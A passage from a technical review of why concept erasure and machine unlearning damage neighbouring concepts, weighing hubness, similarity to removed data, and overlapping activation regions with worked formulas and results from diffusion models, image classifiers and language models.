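
Ting, Washio and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, observed a similar effect in artificial data. They defined distance using the Gaussian kernel, a common similarity measure, and counted the points that were at most 0.5% farther from a query point than its nearest neighbor. The count rose as they increased the number of dimensions from 10 to 10,000. Their data came from random clusters, so the experiment supports the geometric argument but provides little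 evidence about how close real concepts are to one another.

### One-way damage

A fixed cutoff gives all five predictions, so none of them strictly requires neighbor ranks. Ranks are needed to explain one-way damage, where erasing concept A harms concept B but erasing B does not harm A.

Cosine is symmetric, so plain projection cannot produce this pattern in the embeddings. In the worked example, the hub loses 50% when developers remove an ordinary concept, and that concept would also lose 50% if they removed the hub. A fixed cutoff is symmetric too, but neighbor lists can be asymmetric. Under the neighbor rule with k = 1, removing any ordinary concept would harm the hub, while removing the hub would harm only one ordinary concept.

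One-way damage would still be weak evidence for hubness, because simpler causes could produce it. Concept B may be harder to draw than A, so an equal loss ruins B but not A. In closed-form methods, the size of the edit depends on how far the target is from its harmless substitute and how well the list of retained concepts covers the target's direction. Both can differ depending on whether A or B is the target.

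It is also unclear where a ranking would come from, because projection has no step that sorts concepts by closeness and acts on the top k. Developers might introduce a ranking by filling the retain list with the target's nearest neighbors, but this would reverse the prediction. Hubs would then be on most retain lists and be protected the most, while antihubs would be on none.

### Neighbors within a fixed distance

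Hubness researchers have made a claim that challenges the cutoff rule. Radovanović and colleagues state that hubness "does not occur" when neighbors are defined as points within a fixed distance of each other, but they give no measurements to support this. Ting and colleagues repeat the claim and say the reason is unclear. If it were true in general, a fixed cutoff could not produce frequent victims, and the hubness explanation would depend on a ranking step that erasure methods do not seem to have.

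The claim appears to be wrong for the kind of data in which hubs are strongest. For 10,000 Gaussian points in 768 dimensions, a radius can be chosen so that a point has ten others within it on average. By a rough calculation, a point whose squared length is two standard deviations below average then has about 80 others within that radius, a point of average squared length has about two, and a point two standard deviations above average has practically none. These counts are nearly as uneven as those from lists of each point's ten nearest neighbors, where the first of these points appears in about 90 lists.

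Work on random geometric graphs, which link random points that are closer than a set distance, supports this result. Baker and Dettmann (2025), in *Entropy of Random Geometric Graphs in High and Low Dimensions*, studied whether the distances from one point to two others are related. For points spread evenly in a high-dimensional cube, the squared distances have a correlation of 1/7 (a covariance of 1/180 and a variance of 7/180, in suitable units). Their general formula gives a correlation of 1/4 for Gaussian data. A point that is close to one other point is therefore more likely than chance to be close to a third.

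A torus is a cube whose opposite faces are joined, so it has no edge or center. If points are spread evenly on it, the correlation between distances is zero, and the graph becomes purely random as dimension grows, with every pair equally likely to be linked. The graph on an ordinary cube never becomes purely random. Erba, Ariosto and colleagues (2020), in *Random geometric graphs in high dimension*, had already shown such a departure from randomness by counting groups of points that are all linked to one another. They found that their theory for infinite dimension was a good approximation from about 10 dimensions. Neither paper discusses hubness, so connecting correlated distances to hubs requires a small inference.

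Radovanović and colleagues review earlier results showing that nearest-neighbor lists have no hubs on a high-dimensional torus either. Both definitions of a neighbor thus seem to produce hubs in the cube and in Gaussian data, but not on an even torus. The objection may come from experience with low-dimensional graphs, which have no hubs in any case.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the data. For one mildly uneven distribution on the torus, the figures that Baker and Dettmann report imply a correlation of only about 0.002, too small to change the counts much. The effect also depends on how sharply the chance of a link falls with distance. When it falls gradually, the graph becomes purely random in the limit, even in the cube, because nearly equal distances give every pair nearly the same chance. The squared-cosine rule behaves the same way, which is why the hub in the 768-dimensional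 case lost only 3.6 points more than an ordinary concept. The hubness explanation therefore requires a sharp cutoff somewhere between the edit and the measured damage, but it does not require nearest-neighbor ranks.

### Harmless requests near many harmful ones

For refusal training, a useful measure of a harmless prompt's hubness is the number of harmful prompts that have it among their nearest harmless neighbors. A hub by this measure would resemble what harmful prompts have in common and contain little specific to its own subject.

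Suppose, as in the worked example, that each harmful prompt consists of a shared part and a private part. A generic harmless request has a component of 0.6 along the shared part and none along any private part, so its cosine with every harmful prompt is 0.42. A specific look-alike has a component of 0.8 along the private part of one harmful prompt and none along the shared part, so its cosine is 0.57 with that prompt and 0 with the rest. Over 100 harmful prompts, the average similarity is 0.42 for the generic request and 0.006 for the specific one.

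A model that reacts to the closest harmful example is more likely to refuse a harmless question that resembles one specific kind of harmful prompt, while a model that has learned what harmful prompts share is more likely to refuse a generic request. For example, someone planning a surprise party might make the generic request "How do I do this without anyone finding out?", which might be close to prompts about theft, stalking and fraud. A more specific question, about which cleaning products are unsafe to mix, is probably close to prompts about toxic gases and to few others. These are guesses that only the prompts' actual embeddings could confirm.

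The hubness explanation predicts that training a model to refuse any one category of harm would make it more likely to refuse the generic request, while its response to the question about cleaning products would change mainly after training on chemical harms. Ordinary refusal training cannot show this difference because it covers many categories at once. It is closer to removing ten concepts together, which damages the shared direction most.

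The existing evidence is consistent with hubness but does not favor it over similarity. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) plots prompts by their representations inside several language models and finds that harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters. Over-refusal is most likely for harmless prompts near the harmful cluster. The study locates these prompts with a steering vector, the difference between the two clusters. A prompt's position along this vector measures similarity and does not use ranks. If hubs arise from a shared direction, the harmless prompts farthest toward the harmful side would also have the highest k-occurrence, so the two measures would be hard to tell apart.

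### Whether neighbor counts add anything

In concept erasure too, central concepts have both a high k-occurrence and a high average cosine similarity, so a correlation between k-occurrence and damage would not show that hubness caused the damage. Raw similarity alone also predicts the greater damage that Saha and colleagues found for concepts close to the target.

Theory also favors raw similarity in the simplest case. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) studies damage to examples that the model would still have handled correctly if developers had retrained it without the forget set. One of its settings is linear regression, where a model predicts a number as the dot product of its weights and an input. The reason that damage is local there is easy to derive. Every step of gradient ascent on a deleted input x_f changes the weights by some multiple of x_f. However many steps developers take,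 the prediction for a retained input x_q therefore changes by

c·(x_f·x_q)

where c is the same for every retained input. Once the dot product is known, it makes no difference whether x_q is the nearest neighbor of x_f or the thousandth nearest. Large neural networks are not linear, so ranks might still matter in them, but the burden is on the hubness explanation to show how.

A concept can also look like a hub because it is fragile. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that "Bell Cote" (a small structure that holds bells) and "Oboe" were damaged no matter which concept was erased, which at first makes them look like hubs.

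But the original model already scored only about 60% on these two concepts, compared with about 100% on the others. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the concepts that degraded under every erasure were "Bell Cote" and "Projector", which the model had also drawn poorly before any erasure.

Differences in fragility between concepts could easily hide an effect of hubness. In the 768-dimensional case, the hub's disadvantage was 3.6 percentage points of squared length. If some concepts fail after losing 15% and others only after losing 50%, that difference would largely determine which ones fail, and a robust hub could survive removals that ruin a fragile antihub. A fair comparison would therefore need concepts that the original model draws equally well and that have the same cosine with the target but different k-occurrences.

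### Which geometry the edited model uses

Even a careful count of a concept's neighbors may be made in the wrong embedding space. Researchers usually compare concepts using CLIP's text embeddings, which represent a whole prompt as one vector. Stable Diffusion instead uses a separate vector for each token, and its cross-attention layers multiply these vectors by weight matrices that can stretch some directions and shrink others.

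If a weight matrix halves the shared component in the worked example and leaves the private components alone, the cosine between two ordinary concepts falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Removing one of them then removes 4% of another ordinary concept's squared length instead of 25%, and 20% of the hub's instead of 50%. A matrix that stretched the shared component would have the opposite effect. Each cross-attention layer has its own matrices, so a concept could be a hub in one layer and not in the next.

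The geometry can vary greatly between models. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) forecasts damage from the entanglement coefficient κ, the share of a target's activation region that other concepts also occupy. For "castle", κ was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.72 in the larger model SDXL. Within each model, targets with a higher κ caused more damage. If k-occurrence varies as much as κ between models, a list of hubs from one image generator would be of little use for another.

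The same difficulty arises within a single language model, where Nielsen and colleagues found different hubs depending on which vectors they compared. A test of the hubness explanation would have to count neighbors among the vectors that the edit changes, such as the keys and values in an image generator or the internal states that unlearning alters in a language model.

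## The explanation from similarity to the removed data

According to the similarity explanation, an edit damages a concept more the more it overlaps with the removed data. The explanation doesn't require hubs, because only the concept's relation to the target matters. Dolgova and Stich give the most detailed theory of this kind in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, mainly for image classifiers and simplified models of them.

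They measure damage against a retrained model rather than the original because retraining also has side effects. If developers delete half the pictures of couches from a training set, even a perfectly retrained model will probably recognize fewer couches, and it would be unfair to blame the unlearning method for that loss.

SEE and EraseBench compare edited image generators with the original, because retraining a generator without each erased concept would cost far too much. The damage they record may therefore include some that is unavoidable, since a generator trained without images of cats might also draw lynxes less well.

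### One deleted example in linear regression

Dolgova and Stich analyze linear regression, where the prediction is x·θ for an input x and weights θ. They assume that the true relation is linear with random noise of variance σ², that the inputs are normally distributed, and that there are more examples than dimensions. Developers delete one example, x_f, and take T gradient ascent steps of size η on its squared error.

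Each step multiplies the model's error on x_f by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², so this error grows exponentially. The same step shifts the error on a retained example x_q by 2η(x_q·x_f) times the current error on x_f. After T steps, the error on x_q has changed by a times the original error on x_f, where

a = (x_q·x_f)/‖x_f‖² × [(1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)ᵀ − 1]

and the superscript T is the number of steps. In a large data set, the original errors on two examples are almost uncorrelated, so the expected squared error on x_q rises by about a²σ². Retraining would barely change the prediction for x_q. The damage relative to retraining is therefore

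excess error ≈ (x_q·x_f)² · c · σ²

where c is the same for every retained example. The approximation improves as the data set grows.

For example, suppose all vectors have length 1 and η is 0.05, so each step multiplies the error on the deleted example by 1.1. The model's squared error on a retained example was about σ² before unlearning.

| Cosine with the deleted example | Added error after 10 steps | Added error after 20 steps |
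|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.06σ² | 26.6σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.64σ² | 8.2σ² |
| 0.1 | 0.03σ² | 0.33σ² |

After 10 steps, the error on the example with a cosine of 0.1 has barely risen, but after 20 it has risen by a third. Long or aggressive unlearning can thus damage distant concepts without any hubs. At both points, the error on the example with a cosine of 0.9 has risen 81 times as much, so an edit that noticeably harms distant concepts should harm close ones far more.

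The formula depends on the dot product, which is not the same as closeness. The damage is as large for a retained example with a cosine of −0.9 as for one with a cosine of 0.9, and doubling the length of x_q quadruples the damage.

### Random labels

Another common unlearning method, random labeling, keeps the deleted examples in training but gives them new random labels at each step. Dolgova and Stich analyze it in logistic regression, which converts a score x·θ, called the logit, into a probability. They assume that there are at least as many dimensions as examples and that the original and retrained models both fit their training targets exactly.

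If the training does not also shrink the weights, the logit of a retained example x_q differs from its value under retraining by

Σ αᵢ × (change in the logit of deleted example i)

The coefficients αᵢ come from projecting x_q onto the span of the deleted data, which is the set of all sums of multiples of the deleted examples. The part of x_q outside this span does not affect the result.

With a single deleted example and vectors of length 1, α is the cosine. Suppose random labels lower the deleted example's logit from 4 to 0, which takes its probability from 98% to 50%. A retained example of the same class that started at 4 falls to 0.8 (69%) if its cosine with the deleted example is 0.8, but only to 3.2 (96%) if its cosine is 0.2. A departure from retraining is not always harmful, because a retained example of the opposite class with a logit of −4 and a cosine of 0.8 moves to −7.2, which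 makes the model more confident of the right answer.

When many examples are deleted, a concept can overlap heavily with the whole set even if it isn't close to any one of them, so comparing it with each example separately can make it seem safe. If ten deleted examples are perpendicular to one another and x_q has a cosine of 0.3 with each, the part of x_q inside their span has a length of √(10 × 0.3²), or about 0.95.

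The damage stays local only if training stops early. If training on random labels continues indefinitely and also shrinks the weights, the weights approach zero and the model assigns a probability of 50% to everything.

### Why training on retained data is not enough

Developers often also train the model on the retained data. In the same logistic setting, Dolgova and Stich prove that with enough of this training, the unlearned model matches the retrained one on every retained training example, but not necessarily on new examples. Suppose a new example is x_q = r + f, where r is a combination of retained examples and f is a combination of deleted ones. The retrained model, with weights θ, gives it the logit θ·r + θ·f. The unlearned model gives it only θ·r, because training on random labels has made its logit zero on deleted data. Retained training examples have no f part, so both models give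 them the same logit.

Dolgova and Stich attribute the damage to this mismatch in targets. A model retrained without half the couches would still recognize many of the deleted ones, because it learned from the rest. Random labels instead make the model uncertain about all the deleted couches, and therefore also about new couches that resemble them.

### Tests on image classifiers

Dolgova and Stich first tested the theory on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They made a network unlearn every 9, using either 120 steps of gradient ascent or 300 steps of random labeling, and averaged the results over ten repeats. With both methods, digits closer to 9 in the network's representation space lost more accuracy relative to a network retrained without the 9s, though this trend is based on only nine digits.

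Dolgova and Stich's main experiment used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They deleted half the training images of couches and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives accuracy in percent. Influence unlearning directly estimates how deleting the data would change the weights. Local Teacher Distillation is the remedy Dolgova and Stich propose.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
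|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labeling | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

Influence unlearning looks almost perfect on retained images as a whole, but it lost 25 points on the retained couches. When Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the couches, the method lost 2 points overall and 81 on the remaining couches.

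Damage also rose with cosine similarity to the average deleted couch, among both retained and new images. This evidence is weakened because many of the most similar images are also couches, so the damage may come from the label they share with the deleted images rather than their position in the representation space. The MNIST test avoids this problem because no 9s remained.

Random labeling fits the theory less well. It took about as long as ordinary training on the retained images, so it probably included such training. If so, the theory predicts that accuracy will hold on the retained couch images and fall on new ones. Instead, accuracy fell 11 points on the retained images and did not fall on the new ones. This may be because the theory describes training continued to its limit, while this run lasted 20 passes and the model still recognized 73% of the deleted couch images.

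### Local Teacher Distillation

Dolgova and Stich's remedy replaces the random labels with a guess at what the retrained model would predict. They train a small network, the teacher, on the 1,000 retained images closest to the average of the deleted couch images. The teacher is not trained on the deleted images, and its predictions for those images become their new labels. The main model then trains on the relabeled images together with the retained data. The whole process took about 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

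Training the teacher on images close to the deleted ones mattered mainly for matching how much a retrained model would forget, and less for preventing damage to other images. Accuracy on the deleted couches was 20% with a teacher trained on random images, 16% with one trained on distant images, and 53% with the local teacher, compared with 47% after retraining. Accuracy on the retained couches was 96–98% with all three teachers. On new couches, the local teacher's advantage was about 5 points, similar to the variation between runs.

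### Evidence from larger models

Retraining is impractical for larger models, so researchers instead check whether damage rises with similarity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SGPVT* with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They used gradient ascent and a milder variant of it to make LLaVA stop recognizing Joe Biden, then tested it on seven other figures. The cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of these figures' images and Biden's ranged from about 0.4 for Hello Kitty to about 0.7 for Nancy Pelosi. Accuracy fell as similarity rose. But the more similar figures were also politicians, so this result cannot separate the effect of resembling Biden from that of other connections with him.

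Li and colleagues also built a benchmark, MMUBench++, of concepts directly related to each target, such as Melania Trump for Donald Trump. The table gives the accuracy of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA on these related concepts before and after gradient ascent.

| Target | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 93.1 | 18.8 | 91.9 | 86.0 |
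| Taylor Swift | 97.8 | 54.4 | 45.7 | 41.6 |
| Joe Biden | 98.5 | 68.5 | 99.5 | 46.1 |

Accuracy on a general benchmark fell by less than 4 points in every case, so accuracy on the related concepts usually fell much more. But CLIP similarity cannot explain the difference between the two versions, because both use the same CLIP image encoder. Both forgot Trump about equally well, yet the smaller version lost 74 points on concepts related to Trump and the larger one lost 6. For Biden, the larger version lost more.

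Training length also had a large effect, as in the regression formula. With Li and colleagues' own method, accuracy on related concepts was 98% after 5 steps, 72% after 15 and below 1% after 30. General accuracy fell only from 58% to 48%.

That method creates artificial neighbors of the target by rotating parts of its image representation until they have a chosen cosine similarity with the original. It then trains the model to respond to these neighbors as it did before unlearning. With Biden as the target, the method raised the smaller model's accuracy on related concepts from 68.5% to 75.5%. In a similar comparison that added the method's parts one by one, controlling the cosine similarity contributed only 1.9 points, so the gain is weak evidence that cosine similarity itself is what matters.

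### Similar questions in language models

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tested language models on facts from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. A model might have to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize but remember where he was born. Dahal and colleagues chose retained facts with no short chain of links to the forgotten answer. After unlearning, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.85 for the quarter of retained questions least similar to the forgotten ones (mean cosine 0.48) and 0.75 for the most similar quarter (mean cosine 0.61).

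The most similar questions may have been harder from the start, which can't be checked without each quarter's probabilities from before unlearning. The decline may also not be steady. Dahal and colleagues report an average of 0.852 over all retained questions for Llama-3-8B after their own method. If the quarters come from the same run, the two middle ones must average about 0.90, higher than the least similar quarter's average.

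They also prove that an update which moves the target's internal representation must move nearby ones. If the target's representation zᵢ moves by ‖Δzᵢ‖, a neighbor's representation zⱼ moves by at least

‖Δzᵢ‖ − L·‖zⱼ − zᵢ‖·‖Δθ‖

Here ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change in the weights, and L limits how fast the effect of such a change can vary from one representation to another. The result holds for small updates. It gives only a minimum for how far a representation moves, so distant representations could move just as far as nearby ones. A representation can also move without the model's answer becoming wrong.

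Xu, Qu and colleagues found a similar trend in *What Should LLMs Forget*. Unlearning changed the wording of a language model's answers more for retained examples closer to the forget set. When they used the closest retained examples more often during training, the retention score rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, and forgetting hardly changed. The retention questions all concerned close neighbors of the target, so this result mainly shows that training on nearby examples helps preserve the model's performance on them.

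### Concepts that look alike and words that go together

In EraseBench, Amara and colleagues test whether visual resemblance is enough to explain the damage. They include visually similar objects, artists with similar styles, and pairs of words that often occur together, such as needle and thread, lock and key, and sun and moon. The table gives the average loss in classifier accuracy, in percentage points, on the concepts that should have been unaffected.

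| Method | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19.1 | 28.7 | 17.9 |
| UCE | 2.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Receler | 19.6 | 46.2 | 31.0 |
| MACE | 18.6 | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.7 | 41.6 | 23.9 |

Erasing a concept degraded paired words about as much as similar objects under four methods, and more under Receler. A key does not look like a lock, so visual resemblance cannot be the whole explanation. Similarity between text embeddings could explain both results, because CLIP's training captions often mention such words together. But the pairs also include pen and pencil, which do look alike, so the evidence is not clear-cut. Erasing the needle could also spoil pictures of thread if the original model usually drew the two together.

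Text similarity may also explain the uneven damage from erasing "goat" better than visual similarity does. "Sheep" was damaged far more than "bighorn sheep", although a bighorn sheep arguably looks more like a goat. "Sheep and goats" is a common phrase, which might bring those two words closer together in CLIP. Amara and colleagues did not measure the similarity of their concepts, so this is only a guess.

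Their experiments with retain sets, for which the evidence is a set of example images, fit the idea of shared content. After they erased "cat", adding tigers and panthers to the retain set improved the images of related animals, while adding houses, elephants and boats did not prevent distortions. But cats gradually reappeared as they added more related animals. If a cat and a tiger share much of their representation, protecting the tiger also protects part of the cat.

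Images of similar objects had fewer distortions when Amara and colleagues erased near-synonyms together than when they erased one concept alone. The score, on which higher is better, was 78.3% for near-synonyms, 71.9% for one concept, and 71.4% for one concept along with unrelated concepts. This result is harder to reconcile with simple overlap, because removing "cat" together with near-synonyms such as "kitten" should remove at least as much of the surrounding space as removing "cat" alone, and so do at least as much damage.

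### Which similarity counts

A short calculation suggests why no single embedding predicts all of this damage. Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on the target, and g_q the gradient of the loss on another concept. A small step of gradient ascent on the target, of size η, changes the other concept's loss by about η(g_f·g_q). If the edit changes a single weight matrix, this dot product splits into two factors:

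g_f·g_q = (h_f·h_q) × (δ_f·δ_q)

The vectors h are the matrix's inputs for the two concepts. The vectors δ describe how each concept's loss changes when the matrix's output changes.

An embedding can measure at most the similarity of the inputs. Suppose one concept has an input cosine of 0.9 with the target and a δ cosine of 0.1, while another has an input cosine of 0.5 and a δ cosine of 0.8. If all the vectors have length 1, the products are 0.09 and 0.40, so the concept with the less similar input is harmed more than four times as much. If the product is negative, the step improves the other concept. Differences in δ could explain why two versions of LLaVA with the same image encoder were harmed to such different degrees.

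Li and colleagues start their mathematical argument for cosine similarity from a similar formula. They then assume that the overlap between gradients is proportional to the cosine of the embeddings, which is the claim that needs support.

Text embeddings should work best for image generators, because the inputs h to Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers are the tokens' text embeddings. Similarity between tokens therefore gives one of the two factors almost directly. In a language model, the relevant inputs are internal states that change from layer to layer and token to token. Xu and colleagues found that unlearning changed the model's predictions about three times as much at tokens carrying the forgotten fact as at ordinary tokens. A single vector for a whole question could easily miss this difference.

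For this reason, some researchers measure similarity inside the model they edit. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Kumaran, Unni and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity in the classifier's own embedding space to select retained images similar to the removed data. Damage to these images fell when the choice of which weights to change also depended on the weights' importance for retained data. This held across eleven settings, all with the same small image data set and type of network.

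Cosine may also be the wrong measure within a given space. *What Should LLMs Forget* uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely the forget set varies in each direction. With h the representation of a retained example, and μ and Σ the mean and covariance of the forget set, it is

d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Suppose the forget set has a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and the two vary independently. A retained example 3 units from the mean then has a scaled distance of 1 if it lies along the first direction and 6 if it lies along the second, though its ordinary distance is 3 in both cases. Xu and colleagues found that this measure separated forgotten from retained examples better than cosine or ordinary distance. A measure that separates the two sets well may not predict damage well, which their comparison did not test.

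## The explanation from overlapping regions inside the model

Concepts can also overlap in a model's activations, the internal states it computes while processing a prompt. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues argue that erasing a concept must damage any others that share its activations, whichever method developers use. *OrthoEraser* (2026) also attributes much of the damage to overlapping features. *BARRIER* (2026) describes the problem in terms of training, where a method's two goals conflict if it protects some of the activations it has to change.

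### Activation regions and κ

Wang and colleagues work mainly with Stable Diffusion v1.4, which turns random noise into an image over 50 steps. They record the output of one cross-attention layer at step 25 and average it over all positions in the image, so each prompt gives one vector. A concept's activation region is the set of vectors from all prompts whose images show that concept. These vectors are separate points with no volume, so Wang and colleagues widen the region to include everything within a radius ρ of any of them. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target region's volume that other concepts' regions also occupy.

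κ describes the target, whereas k-occurrence describes the concept that might be damaged. κ can therefore help forecast how much harm a removal does, but not which concepts suffer it. A hub in this space would be a concept whose region overlaps those of many targets, which Wang and colleagues did not count.

The researchers estimate κ from samples because these volumes can't be computed directly in a space with so many dimensions. For each target, they choose ten candidate neighbors and three unrelated controls, such as "cactus", and put every concept into the same 50 sentence templates. A candidate counts as a neighbor if its average vector is close enough to the target's. The cutoff is the 25th percentile of the cosine distances (1 minus cosine similarity) between all pairs of concepts in the group. The estimate of κ is the share of the target's vectors that lie within ρ of at least one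 neighbor's vector, where ρ is the median distance between the target's own vectors.

The concepts share templates, so κ is high when replacing "horse" with "mare" changes the activation less than moving "horse" to another sentence usually does. "Mare" alone covers 78% of the "horse" vectors. Adding "pony" raises this to 81%, and adding five more neighbors doesn't raise it further.

The ranking of targets by κ is fairly stable across layers and steps, but the individual values vary. For castle, κ is 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40, and it ranges from 0 to 0.39 across six layers. The published checks on castle also conflict. κ reportedly stays at 0.27 under a stricter cutoff that leaves one neighbor, but each of castle's six neighbors covers only 5–12% of its vectors, so κ with one neighbor could be at most 0.12.

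### The lower bound on damage

The main theorem of Wang and colleagues is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

- ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target after the edit.
- L is the most that the probability of producing a concept can change per unit of distance that the activation moves.
- γ is the average distance that the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts.

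Before the edit, a prompt in the target's region produces the target with probability 1. Afterward, the probability is at most ε, a drop of at least 1 − ε. The probability can fall by at most L per unit of distance the activation moves, so the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a fraction κ of the prompts for other concepts lie in the same region and their activations move just as far, the average movement over all prompts for other concepts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

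Wang and colleagues estimate L at 0.174. With ε = 0.05, every activation in the target's region must move by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5 units. The lower bound on γ is then 0.81 × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 for horse and 0.27 × 5.5 ≈ 1.5 for castle. If κ is above zero, ε and γ cannot both be zero, so perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible.

The estimate of L comes from pairs of prompts given to the unedited model, where 0.174 was large enough for every pair tested. Other pairs might need a larger L, which would lower the bound. The proof also requires L to hold between the original and edited models. ε is hard to measure because it covers every possible prompt. A single prompt that reliably brings the target back makes ε 1 and the bound 0.

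### From the target's region to other concepts' prompts

The weakest step introduces κ, which is a share of the target's region. The average in the theorem depends instead on the share of other concepts' prompts that fall in the overlap, which can be very different. Suppose there are 1,000 other concepts, each with a region as large as the target's. Five of them have 80% of their region inside the target's, all in the same part of it, and the rest don't overlap it. Then κ is 0.8, but only 5 × 0.8/1,000 = 0.4% of the other concepts' prompts fall in the overlap, so the bound on the average should be 200 times lower.

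In their appendix, Wang and colleagues close this gap by assuming the result that the proof needs, which is that at least a fraction κ of other concepts' prompts fall in the overlap. They call this assumption mass-volume regularity and say it holds when prompts sample each concept's region roughly evenly. But if the sampling were even, the fraction would equal the overlap's share of the other concepts' total volume. This share is as large as κ only if all the other concepts together take up no more space than the target.

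Their own measurements also suggest that either L is at least twice the estimate or the share of affected prompts is smaller than κ. When the fine-tuning method STEREO erased horse, it moved the activations for two unrelated concepts, castle and car, by only 2.1 units on average. Most concepts are as unrelated to horses as these two, so the average over all concepts should be close to 2.1, about half of the 4.4 that the bound requires.

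The argument is more plausible when applied only to neighbors. Horse's seven neighbors each cover between 22% and 78% of its vectors, and 50% on average. If all the regions are equally large and prompts sample them evenly, half of the neighbors' prompts fall in horse's region, so the lower bound on their average movement is about 2.7 units. For castle, the share is at most 12% and the bound is at most 0.7. These bounds are lower than the published ones, but the contrast between the two targets is greater.

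Even this version assumes that an edit moves every prompt in the target's region, including prompts for other concepts. Two prompts can have the same activation in one layer and differ elsewhere in the network, so an edit could change one and leave the other unchanged. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer does not determine the image. The theorem is a good reason to expect damage near the target, but it does not prove that every method causes it.

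### Thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4

Wang and colleagues used thirteen methods to erase the concepts castle, cat, horse, bear and dog, one at a time. A classifier based on CLIP gave each image one of 65 labels. In the table, erasure is the percentage of images that received a different label when the prompt named the target. Preservation is the edited model's accuracy on neighbors or unrelated controls, as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

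| Method | Type | Erasure | Neighbors preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | Fine-tuning | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |
| CPE | Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| SLD | During generation | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| RECE | Closed-form | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| TRUST | Fine-tuning | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
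| SAFREE | During generation | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SEOT | During generation | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| UCE | Closed-form | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| EDiff | Fine-tuning | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| SAeUron (without castle) | During generation | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 |

No method averaged both above 90 for erasure and above 80 for neighbor preservation, though TRUST came closest. Twelve of the thirteen methods kept at least 85% of the accuracy on controls, so most of the damage was to neighbors.

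The choice of method still made a large difference. STEREO and CPE erased the target almost equally well, but CPE preserved 72% of the accuracy on neighboring concepts while STEREO preserved only 18%, so most of STEREO's damage was avoidable. STEREO searches for artificial words that bring the target back, then suppresses every direction those words span, which probably removes much of what the target shares with other concepts.

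Methods that spared neighboring concepts often left the model able to generate the target from indirect prompts, such as one about a jockey at a racetrack. After erasure with SEOT, 24.5% of the images from such prompts still showed the target, compared with 3.5% for STEREO.

Some methods passed both thresholds on individual targets. On castle, SEOT scored 98.0 for erasure and 98.2 for preservation, and AdvUnlearn scored 100 and 83.1. On snake, one of five targets that Wang and colleagues added later, ESD scored 97.9 and 81.3. Castle and snake have the lowest κ of the targets, 0.27 and 0.37. The published results for individual targets cover seven of the methods, and none of the seven passed both thresholds on a target with a κ of 0.52 or more.

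The comparison of thirteen methods did not test every method at its best. For example, Wang and colleagues ran UCE without a list of concepts to retain. The comparison also left out the methods from two papers. *SuMa* (2025) reports removing narrow concepts completely while preserving the model's other abilities, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that related concepts stayed largely intact in the same version of Stable Diffusion.

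### Whether damage rises with κ

If overlap causes the damage, targets with a higher κ should lose more of their neighbors. The table compares STEREO with ESD. Its distances measure how far each method moved the activations of prompts for neighbors. They come from a different layer and calculation than the distances above, so the two sets are not comparable.

| Target | κ | STEREO: distance moved | STEREO: neighbors preserved | ESD: distance moved | ESD: neighbors preserved |
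|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 75.9 | 31.96 | 128.4 | 83.03 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 234.2 | 27.60 | 194.8 | 87.35 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 233.4 | 14.71 | 213.6 | 81.12 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 240.9 | 13.75 | 221.0 | 58.02 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 257.0 | 1.81 | 235.4 | 93.51 |

STEREO's neighbor preservation falls at every step as κ rises (a rank correlation of −1). AdvUnlearn's does too, from 83.1 for castle to 63.1 for dog. But there are only five targets, and four of them have κ between 0.77 and 0.89. ESD has almost no such trend and preserved neighbors best for dog, the target with the highest κ. Weak erasure explains part of this, since the classifier still recognized a dog in 25% of ESD's images.

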